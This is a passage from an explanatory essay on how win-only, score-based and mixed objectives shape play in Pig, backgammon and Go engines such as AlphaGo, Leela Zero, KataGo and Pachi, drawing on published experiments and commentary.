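Watching the opponent's score gives only a small advantage. Crocce and Mordecki simulated 10 million games between the optimal policy and an earlier one, by John Haigh and Manfred Roters, that minimises the expected number of turns needed to reach 200. The earlier policy depends on the player's own shortfall but not the opponent's. The optimal policy won only 52% of the games because the two policies agree in much of the game, though they can differ sharply near the end.

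Neller and Presser's solution of the 100-point game gives the first player a 53.1% chance of winning when both sides play optimally. People can't memorise the full policy, so *Practical Play of the Dice Game Pig* (Neller and Presser, 2010) presents a simpler rule that uses only three whole numbers. If either player has 71 or more, the player whose turn it is rolls for the win. Otherwise, that player holds at 21 plus one-eighth of the opponent's lead. A player who is 40 points behind holds at 26, and one who is 40 points ahead holds at 16. The rule has a disadvantage of 0.9% against optimal play, compared with 8% for always holding at 20.

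### Changing how the game pays

Crocce and Mordecki also solved the 200-point game with a different payoff, in which the loser pays the winner the difference between 200 and the loser's score. Beating an opponent who has 50 points is worth 150, and beating one who has 190 is worth 10. Under this payoff, a player whose score plus turn total is close to 200 keeps rolling whatever the opponent's score.

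Suppose a player started the turn with 175 points, has a turn total of 20, and needs 5 more to win, while the opponent has no points. Rolling for the last 5 succeeds 75% of the time, and failure loses the 20 points from this turn. A player who cares only about winning should hold. Either choice wins more than 99.9% of the time, but holding at 195 while the opponent still needs 200 is slightly safer than risking a return to 175.

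A player whose payoff is the point difference must also consider how many points the opponent will score before the game ends. If the player tries to finish on every later turn, holding gives the opponent an average of 1.34 more turns, while rolling now gives the opponent 0.85. Each of those turns lowers the player's payoff by about eight points, so rolling is better by about four points on average, even though it is riskier. A player who cares only about winning would hold, accepting a smaller average margin for a tiny gain in safety.

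Another of their variants requires players to reach exactly 200, and going over ends the turn with nothing banked. The optimal policy still stops at about 20 early on, but it never becomes as risky as in the ordinary game. An opponent on 198 wins the ordinary game on the next turn with probability 5/6, but in this variant only a roll of 2 wins, so the probability is 1/6. Passing the die is therefore much less dangerous, and the player has less reason to risk everything on the current turn. Winning is all that counts in both versions, so an opponent near the target justifies desperate play only if that opponent is likely to finish soon.

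### Double wins in backgammon

Backgammon is too large to solve completely, but a player's chance of winning a match can be calculated exactly from given chances of each result in a single game. Two players roll dice to race their pieces around and off a board. A player who finishes before the opponent has removed any pieces wins a *gammon*, worth two points instead of one. The first player to reach an agreed number of points wins the match.

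Take a match to five points between equal players, and ignore the doubling cube, which players can use to raise the stakes. In some position, a player can choose between two plans with these invented chances:

- **Safe play** wins a single game 50% of the time, wins a gammon 5% of the time and loses a single game 45% of the time.
- **An attack** wins a single game 25% of the time, wins a gammon 25% of the time and loses a single game 50% of the time.

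| What the player maximises | Safe play | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average points from this game | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Chance of winning the match when behind 3–4 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Chance of winning the match when ahead 4–3 | 77.5% | 75% |

A gammon wins the match for the trailing player, while a single win only ties it at 4–4. The leader takes the match with any win, so the second point of a gammon is worth nothing to them. The leader should therefore play safe in a position where both the trailing player and a player maximising average points should attack.

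### When the odds are only estimates

All these policies depend on the player knowing the odds. If the roulette gambler thinks her chance of winning each bet is 20/38 when it is really 18/38, timid play looks almost certain to succeed, and she will choose it. Her real chance of reaching $100 is then 0.5% instead of 47.4%. An observer would see a long run of cautious bets, but the cause would be her mistake about the odds. The exact solution gives the best stake for each set of odds, but not the odds an imperfect agent will believe.

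It also can't predict what an agent will do when its options give nearly the same chance of winning, as with the Pig player who has 175 banked and a turn total of 20 against an opponent with no points. An exact solver holds every time, but an engine that estimates from sampled games could easily roll. An observer couldn't distinguish that roll from one made deliberately by a player maximizing the score difference.

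## How win-only Go programs behave when winning and losing

Like the imperfect Pig player, Go engines have to estimate their chances from samples. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself, with a reward that depended only on winning. Several later programs use the same reward. These programs often give points away when ahead and sometimes play very strange moves when behind. Some of these moves fit risk choice and some fit a flat signal, but others come from misjudgement and have little to do with the objective.

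### Points given away while ahead

Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 of one published AlphaGo game as examples of suboptimal endgame play. They see such play in many of the program's published games that didn't end in resignation, and attribute it to the win-or-lose reward.

Michael Redmond, an American professional with the top rank of 9-dan, also noticed AlphaGo giving up points when ahead as he reviewed its games against itself in a video series. The winning side might lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves left, then play enough poor moves to win by only half a point. These moves never changed who won. Redmond's explanation is that the win was already certain and the margin made no difference to the program.

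The habit isn't limited to DeepMind's software. Leela Zero is an open-source program built to the published design of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero. Morandin and colleagues, who built their own engine from its code, list Leela Zero among the programs that choose suboptimal moves when ahead and often win by small margins.

A concession counts as a risk choice if it removes some uncertainty, for example by defending against an invasion that might have worked. The moves Redmond describes made the win no safer, so the better explanation is a flat signal, meaning that the objective didn't reward keeping the extra points. The half-point win over Ke Jie is harder to classify. Hassabis explained it as a preference for less risk, but the same game could also contain moves that gave up points without making the win safer. To tell the two kinds of concession apart, an observer would need the program's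 win rate for each move it played and for the higher-scoring move it rejected.

Final margins alone are weak evidence because losing players usually resign, so the games that reach a count tend to be close. All five of AlphaGo's games against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 ended in resignation, and so did two of its three games against Ke Jie. The half-point win was the only one of the eight games that was counted. Redmond's observation is more informative because he followed the lead as it shrank.

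### Solid play and a dead group

Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015, wrote DeepMind's commentary on the Lee match, which includes some of the program's win rates. *Game 5* gives six win rates for the last game, rising from 56% after move 26 to 92% at move 144.

When AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was 84%, Lee tried to reduce its territory in the centre. AlphaGo did not try to protect the territory and soon played a solid one-space jump instead. Fan took this as a sign that the program's estimate was very favourable, and by move 106 it had reached 86%. This looks like risk choice, since AlphaGo gave up some territory and kept a sturdier position. Even when the estimate was 92%, Fan judged the gap in points to be small.

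An earlier move in the same game could easily be mistaken for slack play. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, although many commentators had already found a strong continuation. Fan calls the choice foolish from the viewpoint of a human looking for the best move, but the win rate barely changed.

A flat signal can't explain this, because AlphaGo's estimated win rate was still far from 100%. The estimate was 56% at move 26 and only passed 70% around move 68. Under the normal model, an extra point at a 70% win rate raises that rate by 87% as much as it would in an even game with the same spread. AlphaGo's evaluation must have included compensation elsewhere. Fan suggests it came from the dead stones, which made a large move at the bottom of the board work at move 60 when it would have failed before.

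Hassabis (2016) similarly says in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early move in that game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative new idea.

### Whether spare points matter

A win-only program that gives away spare points makes no mistake by its own objective. An Younggil, a professional who commented on the Lee match, suggested that a slack-looking AlphaGo move might be less a mistake than a "declaration of victory". The same is true of a losing program that attacks everywhere and turns a ten-point loss into a thirty-point one, because its objective treats both losses the same.

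One argument for keeping spare points is that they protect a program against its own misjudgements. For example, a program might lead by 2.5 points and rate two moves as equally certain wins, even though one of them gives up two points. If in, say, 3% of such positions it has misread something worth two points, it still wins those games by half a point if it keeps its full lead, but loses them if it gives the two points away.

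Giving away spare points can be a mistake even when only winning matters. If a program loses three more games in a hundred by doing so, it has done worse by the win-only objective. The fault is in its estimated win rate, which should include the chance that it has misread the board. With an accurate estimate, the program would keep its spare points until nothing uncertain remained and giving them away no longer risked the game. Spare points only protect against errors smaller than the lead, so a few won't help a program that has misjudged whether a large group is alive.

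Researchers can measure how often a strong engine misreads a narrow endgame. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) compared KataGo with a program that exactly solves Go endgames in which safe stones divide the remaining fights into separate areas. The solver calculates the value of each area and combines the results to find the best move.

The tests started with 22 puzzles from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames. In each one, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so White can't lose a point without losing the game. The tests also used a version of each puzzle with more clearly separated areas, positions from the solver's perfect games, and smaller endgames made from parts of one puzzle. The table shows how often KataGo's stronger network chose a correct move.

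| Test positions | Number | Network alone | With a search of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have between four and ten winning moves. But a player has to find a winning move on every turn, so small error rates add up. In matches against the solver from the perfect-game positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time with 500 visits per move.

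More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the stronger network's success rate rose and then began to fall. In one modified puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. Its estimated win rates for the losing moves stayed high throughout. In one original puzzle, it rated every move below 40%, including the only one that wins.

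These errors show that even a very strong engine can be wrong about a half-point win, which supports the case for keeping a reserve of points. They aren't evidence of what a win-only objective does, because KataGo's search also takes score into account. The puzzles are deliberately difficult, so the error rate in ordinary games is probably lower than one in eleven.

Another of their results is closer to slack play. In many positions, one move improves its local area more than any other. That move is always correct, but other moves often win too. With a search of 100 visits, KataGo's stronger network found a correct move in all 345 such positions made from parts of one puzzle, but it found the strongest local move in only 73.8% of them. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win and doesn't learn the small differences between moves, though they didn't test this explanation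 in detail.

Programs trained only on wins and losses also fall short of perfect play in simpler games. In Chomp, players take turns removing squares from a grid, and the one who takthe poisoned corner loses. AlphaZero-style programs play it strongly but don't consistently find the move that preserves a winning position. Indifference to the score can't explain these mistakes, because Chomp has no margin of victory.

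### The fourth game against Lee Sedol

Lee lost the first three games of his match with AlphaGo and won the fourth, playing White, on 13 March 2016. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016), Redmond explained that Lee's strategy was to take secure territory early, let AlphaGo build a large framework and invade it at the last minute.

According to Hassabis, AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. At move 78, Lee wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's framework, and AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that its value network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% on move 79, and that the estimate "dived on move 87". WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes him explaining that when he said the program "thought" something, he meant only the output of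 this network. AlphaGo therefore played moves 79, 81, 83 and 85 before its estimate fell sharply.

Move 78 may not have been sound, though commentators called it brilliant. Garlock reports that Redmond became convinced the move didn't work after reviewing the game with the DeepMind team. On a Go forum, in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, apetresc (2016) asked whether a different reply would have left White with nothing better than a *ko*, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. White probably would have lost that fight, because Black had many *ko threats*, moves a player makes elsewhere to force a reply before recapturing.

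If Redmond is right, AlphaGo still had a good position after move 78 and lost it with its reply. One popular explanation was that AlphaGo had put the probability of Lee's move at about 1 in 10,000, so its search ignored it. This would explain why the program didn't prepare for the move, but AlphaGo chose move 79 after Lee had played, so it must also have misjudged what would follow.

Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had started strongly but come under pressure, and that Lee had been too good for it, according to the Korean technology site beSUCCESS. Lee told reporters that AlphaGo responded badly to an unexpected move, the German broadcaster DW reported. He also thought it had more trouble playing Black.

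Neither risk choice nor a flat signal explains move 79. At 70%, the program was ahead, but not by enough for its moves to look alike, and nobody has suggested that it deliberately traded points for safety in its reply. A score-maximising engine could have made the same mistake if it had misread the same fight. Wu, writing for the trading firm Jane Street, lists large-scale fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman Go programs, including the KataGo of the time, even though it gave some weight to score.

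AlphaGo's play after its estimate fell is harder to explain. In *Go champion strikes back to score first victory against AI*, Yoon (2016) reports several "strange" moves in the middle of the game. apetresc writes that once White's centre group had broken out, AlphaGo "basically melted down" and threw away its *aji*, the possibilities that remain around weak or captured stones. Other observers noticed that some of its moves used up its own ko threats. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

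A losing player can reasonably gamble on a complicated fight or an invasion, which widens the range of possible results. Using up ko threats and aji narrows that range by removing chances the player might need later, so it doesn't look like a sensible way to take risks.

AlphaGo's possible moves probably still differed in estimated value for much of the time after its estimated chance of winning dropped. It played on for more than 90 moves, although its designers had programmed it to resign when the estimate became low enough. The moves could have had nearly equal values if the estimate had fallen close to zero. Another known weakness of game-playing programs could explain why it chose bad moves over better ones.

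### The horizon effect

A program that searches a limited number of moves ahead can't detect a loss beyond that limit. It may then choose moves that only postpone the loss, because they push it past the limit. Chess programmers call this the *horizon effect*.

Suppose a program searches four moves ahead and finds that its opponent will capture a 20-point group on the fourth move. If it first makes a threat that loses one point but that the opponent has to answer, the capture comes on the sixth move, beyond its search. The threat appears to save 19 points. After the opponent answers, the program faces the same choice and makes another threat. After five threats, it has lost five points and will still lose the group.

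Monte Carlo tree search has no fixed depth, but it examines long continuations less thoroughly than short ones, so delaying a loss can still hide it from the search. Averaging over sampled continuations causes a related problem, because the opponent ignores the program's threat in some of them.

Say a losing program has a 2% chance of winning. It considers a threat that would lower this to 1.5% if the opponent answers and raise it to 90% if the opponent doesn't. Any competent opponent will answer. If 5% of the program's playouts fail to include the answer, the estimated win rate after the threat is

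0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 5.9%

The threat looks almost three times as good as doing nothing. If further search cuts the share of unanswered threats to 0.5%, the estimate falls to about 1.9%, and the program correctly does not play the threat. This is one way a losing program can end up choosing the moves its playouts misjudge most, as Baudiš describes.

The program rates such a threat clearly above its other moves because of an error, though an observer might mistake the threat for a desperate gamble or a random choice between hopeless moves. The tests for separating risk choice from a flat signal give a different pair of results here.

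| Cause of the odd move | Effect of a more accurate search | Effect of a small reward for margin |
|---|---|---|
| Risk choice | The move remains | The move remains if the change in risk is worth enough |
| Flat signal | The move becomes less common | The move becomes much less common |
| Horizon effect | The move becomes less common | The move often remains |

Rewarding margin often doesn't help with the horizon effect, because the program wrongly predicts that the threat will save points as well. In the fixed-depth example, a program that maximises score makes all five threats. The horizon effect therefore doesn't depend on a win-only objective, although a program has more reason to delay a bad outcome when it is losing.

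Reports that AlphaGo used up its forcing moves in the fourth game are consistent with the effect but don't prove it. Proving it would require showing that the program kept rating the threats highly until it searched deeply enough to find the obvious replies.

### Starting far behind in handicap games

In an ordinary game, a program usually falls far behind only after making a mistake, so it is hard to separate the effect of losing from the effect of whatever it misjudged. A handicap game partly avoids this problem because the stronger player starts behind.

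Writing for Jane Street, Wu says that programs trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, play handicap games badly. He writes that when every move looks almost certain to lose, they "lose any idea of how to play" unless they have a second signal such as score. One of his examples is ELF OpenGo, Facebook's large-scale recreation of AlphaZero. Morandin and colleagues also report that win-only programs play handicap games badly, and they give a similar reason, that the win rate isn't informative in those positions.

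The search rule that they describe for Leela Zero makes the problem easier to see. At each step, the search explores the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + C × P(a) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average win rate found so far for move a, and P(a) is the probability the neural network gives move a before any search. N is the number of positions examined from the current one, n(a) is the number examined after move a, and C is a constant that controls how widely the search explores.

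When every Q(a) is close to zero, the second part of the formula determines which moves the search visits. It favours moves with a high P(a) until their visit counts grow, so the visits end up roughly in proportion to P(a). Leela Zero plays the move with the most visits, which is then usually the network's first guess, so the search has added almost nothing.

That guess may still be good if the network has learned how to play from behind. But Leela Zero's network is trained to match the visit counts of its own searches. In hopeless positions, those counts mostly repeat the network's earlier guesses, with some noise, so training does little to correct them. Such positions are also rare in training, because the games start with a normal komi and usually end when the losing side resigns. The program's poor handicap play could therefore come from win estimates that barely differ between moves,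 from too little training on lopsided positions, or from both.

A win-only program can still win from far behind. In DeepMind's tests, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan gave other leading programs four handicap stones and won more than 75% of those games. It started them more than 40 points behind, based on Baudiš's figure of about 14 points for each extra stone.

Several things may have helped AlphaGo. Its network had learned moves from human games, so its guesses in unfamiliar positions were probably sensible. Its opponents were also much weaker, and a search based on strong replies underestimates the chances of beating them. The start of a game also leaves plenty of time for the result to change. With a spread of 20 points, a program that is 42 points behind still has a 1.8% chance of winning, and each point it recovers adds about 0.22 percentage points. The sampling error from 10,000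 independent playouts is about 0.13 percentage points, so the program can detect a move that wastes two or three points.

Wu credits KataGo's better handicap play to its secondary reward for score. This is plausible, but KataGo also differs from ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero in its network, its training games and the extra quantities it learns to predict. A later comparison with AlphaGo also leaves room for other explanations. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review by AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead after Lee's move 78, but KataGo may have read the fight better. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to run the same network and search twice from the same positions, once for wins alone and once with a reward for score.

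## Programs that maximise score alone

Go programmers started by rewarding programs for points, which is also the obvious remedy for a win-only program that gives points away because its objective ignores them. These early programs maximised territory, and they could lose games they were winning easily.

*Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees* (Chen, 2004) describes a tournament game that Chen's program Go Intellect lost by maximising territory. Go Intellect was playing Black and led by about 20 points. One move would have saved a critical group and practically settled the game, but the program chose another that seemed to gain more territory within the few moves it could search. White later killed the group and won. Chen points out that maximising territory would make sense in a match played for a dollar a point, but a tournament counts only wins.

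Chen then built a version that maximised its chance of winning. It worked well when every group on the board was safe, but when groups were fighting for survival, it played slightly worse than the original because it couldn't estimate the chances of each outcome accurately. A program can therefore do worse with the right objective if that objective is harder to estimate. Chen had more success when he kept the territory score and corrected it, for example by adding ten points whenever the estimated chance of winning passed 99%.

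### From average points to average wins

The first Monte Carlo Go programs also chose moves by score. Bernd Brügmann's Gobble, from 1993, valued a move by the average score of the random games that began with it. Crazy Stone, which Coulom introduced in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, averaged scores too. On a nine-by-nine board, it won 25% of its games against GNU Go, a conventional program, with 4 minutes of thinking time per game, and 36% with 16 minutes.

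The switch to wins came within months. Cazenave reports in *Playing the Right Atari* that the version of Crazy Stone that won the nine-by-nine event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad used the percentage of playouts won. Wang and Gelly made the same choice for their program MoGo because, they write in *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, a score of 0 or 1 is "much more robust" than a territory score.

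None of these papers compares the two kinds of average experimentally. Coulom reports results for points only. Wang and Gelly give no figures for their remark, and their experiments measure other changes, such as the local patterns that raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%.

Cazenave's rebuilt Crazy Stone, which averaged wins, beat GNU Go in about half of their games, compared with 36% for the original. Some of that difference may come from his program's different rule for exploring moves and the extra time it often had. If the original made about 30 moves a game, its 16 minutes came to roughly 32 seconds a move. With 32 seconds of processor time a move, Cazenave's program won 41%. This five-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about six points, and the two programs ran on different computers.

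Programmers chose to maximise wins on the basis of their own tests, and Morandin and colleagues report that the strongest programs have generally done so ever since. By 2007, Crazy Stone played in the style that goes with a win-only objective, which *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007) illustrates with a game under the heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot".

### How a rare large win misleads a search

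Morandin and colleagues explain why averaging points could weaken a program. In a search that averages over many positions, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. Suppose White is slightly ahead and has two moves with these invented results:

| Move | Possible results | Average margin | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | Win by 0.5 (95%) or lose by 5.5 (5%) | +0.2 | 95% |
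| Invade | Win by 40.5 (20%) or lose by 7.5 (80%) | +2.1 | 20% |

A program that maximises its average score invades, even though this lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 20%. It would invade whenever the chance of the huge win was above about 16%.

By the program's own objective, whether the invasion is a mistake depends on whether the 20% is accurate. If the opponent would misplay the defence one time in five, the program gains points on average by invading, and a better search would not change its choice. But the 20% may come from playouts in which the opponent replies badly, as with the losing program's threats described earlier. If further search cut it to 1%, the invasion's average would fall to about −7 and the program would defend. The same misjudgement would not change the choice of a program that averages wins here, since even an inflated 20% is far below 95%.

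Average margins are also sensitive to freak results. If 1 playout in 100 ends with White capturing the entire nine-by-nine board and winning by 88.5 points instead of half a point, the average margin rises by 0.88 points, enough to lift the move above one that is really half a point better. The win rate doesn't change, because White wins that playout either way. This insensitivity to freak results is probably what Wang and Gelly mean by robustness.

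In the normal model, which has no freak results, detecting a wasted point takes fewer playouts with average margins than with win rates, even in a close game. Which measure works better in practice therefore depends on how often playouts produce extreme scores that good play would not.

### Games where points worked better

Carcassonne is a board game in which players draw tiles at random and score points for the roads, cities and other features they build. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees* (2021) compares two Monte Carlo tree search programs that play it, each with 400 playouts. One received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the other received the difference in scores. The score-based program won 45 games to 4 when it moved first and 48 to 2 when it moved second.

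The score-based program won far more often, even though only its opponent was maximising wins. With so few playouts to divide among the possible moves, the extra information in each score margin may have mattered more than the risk of chasing large wins. The search settings could also explain part of the gap. In a tree search, an exploration bonus suited to values between −1 and 1 has little effect on values in the tens, so unless the programmer rescales it, changing the reward also changes how widely the program searches.

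*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) describes an agent that trained on the video game's built-in score against an easy opponent. The score was the wrong objective, because the agent could miss its best chance to win by raising its score instead of attacking the enemy base. Against a harder opponent, an agent that trained only on wins and losses did worse than one that used a hand-designed reward, probably because winning was too hard to learn from.

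### Leela Zero Score

By the time of AlphaGo, programmers widely believed that its training method would fail with score as the target. Pasqualini and colleagues called this folklore because they could find no published evidence for it, and they built Leela Zero Score to test it. The program is a version of Leela Zero for the nine-by-nine board. Its network predicts the final margin instead of the winner, and its search chooses moves by expected margin.

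They also removed two features that make sense only for a program whose objective is to win. Leela Zero can end a training game by passing as soon as doing so would win, and it can resign. A score maximiser should play on in both cases, since it may still gain points.

Training ran in cycles:

1. The current best network played 2,000 games against itself, with extra randomness in the first 15 moves.
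2. A new network trained on positions from recent cycles.
3. The new network played 400 games against the current best, and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them.

The third step, known as *gating*, counted wins, not points, because Pasqualini and colleagues wanted a network that was good at winning through maximising score. With a threshold of 220 wins, a candidate as strong as the current best would pass by luck less than 3% of the time.

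When progress stalled, the researchers enlarged the network, eventually from 2 layers to 12. They also raised the number of positions examined per move from 100 to as many as 850. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a promotion, and the program reached that point after 1.4 million self-play games. The last enlargement, at about 900,000 games, had brought no relevant improvement.

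The program had learned to play sensible Go, but it had clear weaknesses. Carlo Metta, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against the best network. The network had 400 visits per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five. It won one of the 20,000-visit games and had held a clear advantage in several of the games it lost.

Metta often seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to foresee its opponent's sacrifices. In several balanced positions, it tried to increase its margin when it could have settled for a narrow win, and attacked so recklessly that it lost. Pasqualini and colleagues suggest that this pursuit of a larger margin may be a direct effect of training on score.

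For a measure of strength, they compared it with their own engine SAI, which trained on wins and losses and played these games to maximise its win rate. They used *Elo ratings*, a scale on which a 400-point advantage means ten expected wins for every loss. In total, 14 networks from the score-based run played 207 matches of 20 games against 32 SAI networks of roughly similar strength. The score-based program was weaker throughout training. After the first 200,000 self-play games it stayed about 1,500 points behind, which implies odds of

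10^(1500/400) ≈ 5,600 to 1

against it in a game with the corresponding SAI network.

This figure is an extrapolation, since the matches paired networks that were much closer in strength. The score-based program was clearly weaker than SAI, but some preliminary games suggest that its true odds against SAI's best network could be much shorter than 5,600 to 1. Its best network won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000. The Elo formula predicts that it would then win about 5% against one rated about 3,500, but it won 15.5%.

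### A wrong objective or a harder target

This program was weaker in the experiment. Maximising score may have led it to choose moves that gained points but made it less likely to win. Alternatively, it may have been worse at predicting its target, in which case it would have played badly even when judged by score.

The reckless attacks differ from the invasion in the two-move example, where the program accepts a lower chance of winning in return for a higher average margin. An attack that nearly always fails lowers both. Pasqualini and colleagues call the attacks "self-delusional", which suggests that the program misjudged them. Its reluctance to sacrifice stones is also hard to attribute to the objective, because a sacrifice that improves the final score is good for a score maximiser too. Score maximisers and programs that maximise the chance of winning should differ only over sacrifices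 that lose points overall but make the win safer. Failing to foresee an opponent's sacrifice is a reading error.

Average margins would help to separate the explanations. If a program lost games only because it maximised score rather than wins, its average margin should still be good, with a few very large wins offsetting many narrow defeats. Pasqualini and colleagues report wins and Elo ratings, which aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

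There are good reasons to expect score to be harder to learn than win or loss. One traditional argument is that a single point can change the winner, which would make training on score unstable. Another is that training on score with squared error, which Leela Zero's network uses to learn its value estimate, would put most of the weight on large fights and very little on the single points that decide close games. Misjudging a group worth 40 points would count 1,600 times as much as misjudging one point. With a win-or-loss target, a wrong prediction of the winner counts the same at every margin. Score can still be learned, since KataGo's network, which is much stronger than Leela Zero's, predicts the margin alongside the winner.

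The search may have added to the problem. Pasqualini and colleagues divided margins by 81, the number of points on the board, to fit them into Leela Zero's search. A one-point mistake then lowers a move's value by only about 0.012. In the close game used as an example earlier, the same mistake lowered the win rate by 0.12, and at the very end of a game it can lower it from 1 to 0. A smaller exploration bonus could compensate, but Pasqualini and colleagues don't list one among their changes. If the bonus stayed the same, small differences in score had little influence on which moves the search explored, although using score was supposed to make those differences matter. The program would then make mistakes in close games even with a perfectly good objective and an accurate network.

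The evidence also comes from a single training run, in which the researchers watched the program's progress to decide when to enlarge the network and slow its learning. SAI differed from the program in more than its target, because its network predicts a curve of win rates for different margins. The small board also limits the result. A single dead group can cover much of a nine-by-nine board, so the swings in score are large compared with the half point that may decide the game. The balance between large fights and small gains could be different on a full-sized board.

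Promoting networks by wins makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose a new network gained three points a game on average but won only 52% of its 400 games against the current best. It would have improved at scoring, which its training rewarded, but the promotion test would reject it and the old network would keep producing the training games. The 40 failed candidates at the end of the run therefore show that the program had stopped getting better at winning, though it may still have been getting better at scoring. The test could also have helped by rejecting networks that gained points through reckless attacks.

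## Engines that combine winning with score

Leela Zero Score replaced the win rate with score. Most programmers who wanted to stop an engine from wasting points kept winning the game as the main objective and gave score a smaller role. Some added a bonus for margin, some changed the score threshold for a win, and KataGo's author added a bonus measured from a reference point that moves during the game.

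### A small bonus for margin

In his Go engine Pachi, Baudiš set aside a little of each playout's value for score. The value is

0.92 × result + 0.04 + 0.04 × (margin / 40)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the margin is negative for a loss, and anything beyond 40 points counts as 40.

| Playout ends in | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss by 40 or more | 0 |
| Loss by half a point | 0.0395 |
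| Win by half a point | 0.9605 |
| Win by 40 or more | 1 |

In this mixed utility, the narrowest win is worth at least 0.92 more than the narrowest loss. An extra point of margin adds 0.001, about as much as a tenth of a percentage point of winning probability. Baudiš credits the idea to Fuego, another open-source program. Brian Sheppard, who used the same kind of tie-breaker in his own program, later remembered it as Pachi's invention.

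A bonus this small hardly matters in a close game but can decide the move in a lopsided one. The next table compares the value of one extra point with the sampling error of the engine's estimate, again assuming 10,000 independent playouts and a spread of 5 points in the final margin.

| Expected margin | Wins only: value of a point ÷ sampling error | With Pachi's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
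| 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14 |

With the bonus, the engine easily detects a wasted point even at a lead of 20. But the bonus is too small to stop the engine from trading points for safety. The safe move from the theory section gives up four points, which lowers the bonus by 0.004, but its extra wins add 0.020.

Baudiš gives win rates for many parts of Pachi, but not for its use of the score margin. He suggests that giving margin more weight in suitable situations, such as certain stages of the game, might improve both the program's results and how its moves look.

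The 40-point cap also keeps the bonus from helping White choose moves early in a game with nine handicap stones. White starts more than 100 points behind, so nearly every early playout ends in a loss by more than 40 points and counts as exactly zero.

### Dynamic komi

Go players had long suggested a different remedy, *dynamic komi*, in which the program changes the komi in its own playouts until the position looks roughly even. For example, a program that leads by 20 points might give its opponent 20 extra points in the playouts, so that it has to keep its whole lead to win them. The real komi stays the same. Programmers were sceptical because the method deliberately puts an error into the search.

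Baudiš tested three ways to set the adjustment:

- In handicap games, Black charges itself 7 points for each handicap stone at the start and reduces the charge steadily to zero by move 200. With six stones, the charge is 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100.
- The program follows the average score of its playouts, making large corrections early in the game and very small ones later.
- The program follows its win rate. If the rate rises above 50%, the program charges itself one more point, and if the rate falls below 45%, it takes one point back.

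The last method needs safeguards. Near the end of a game, one point of komi can swing the win rate from high to low, so the program could keep switching between two komi values. Pachi therefore records any point penalty that pushed its win rate below 45% and never gives itself one that large again. A losing program can give itself at most 30 points of help. This help ends when the game is about 95% complete, so that the program can detect a lost position and resign.

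In even games against a copy of Pachi without dynamic komi, the version that followed its win rate won 54.2% with 3.6 minutes per game and 59.4% with 20 minutes. The version that followed the average score won 46%. Against GNU Go, the win-rate version won 29.0% and ordinary Pachi won 27.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. Baudiš warns that games between versions of one program often exaggerate an improvement, so the true gain in even games may be small.

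The benefit was clearer in handicap games. Following the win rate helped Pachi when it received handicap stones and when it gave them, while the fixed schedule helped only when it received them. But GNU Go on a weak setting, playing against its own stronger setting, still made better use of its handicap stones than Pachi did. Baudiš cautions that this may be partly because GNU Go was playing against itself.

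Dynamic komi restores the difference between good and bad moves by making the program aim at a false winning threshold, but this can make safe moves look bad. Suppose the program leads by 10 points with a spread of 5 and gives itself a 10-point handicap. Its ordinary move now appears to win 50% of the time. A safe move that lowers the lead to 6 and the spread to 2 appears to win only 2% of the time, although it actually makes a win more likely.

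The same thing happens when a player 10 points behind considers the earlier wild move, which gives up two points to widen the spread from 5 to 12. After 10 points of imaginary help, the move appears to lower the chance of winning from 50% to 43%. A program that treats every game as even has no reason to give up points to raise or lower its risk, so it behaves much like a score maximiser.

Patience can still be right for the stronger player in a handicap game. According to Baudiš, strong human players who start far behind wait for the opponent's mistakes and catch up gradually. They don't need risky moves that widen the spread of results, because a weaker opponent will probably lose points anyway.

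### One network for many thresholds

AlphaGo's value network predicted the winner only for a komi of 7.5, so it couldn't predict the winner if the program changed the komi. Even a one-point mismatch can matter, as it did when the Japanese program DeepZenGo lost a championship game to the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. The game was played with a komi of 6.5, but DeepZenGo used a network trained for 7.5.

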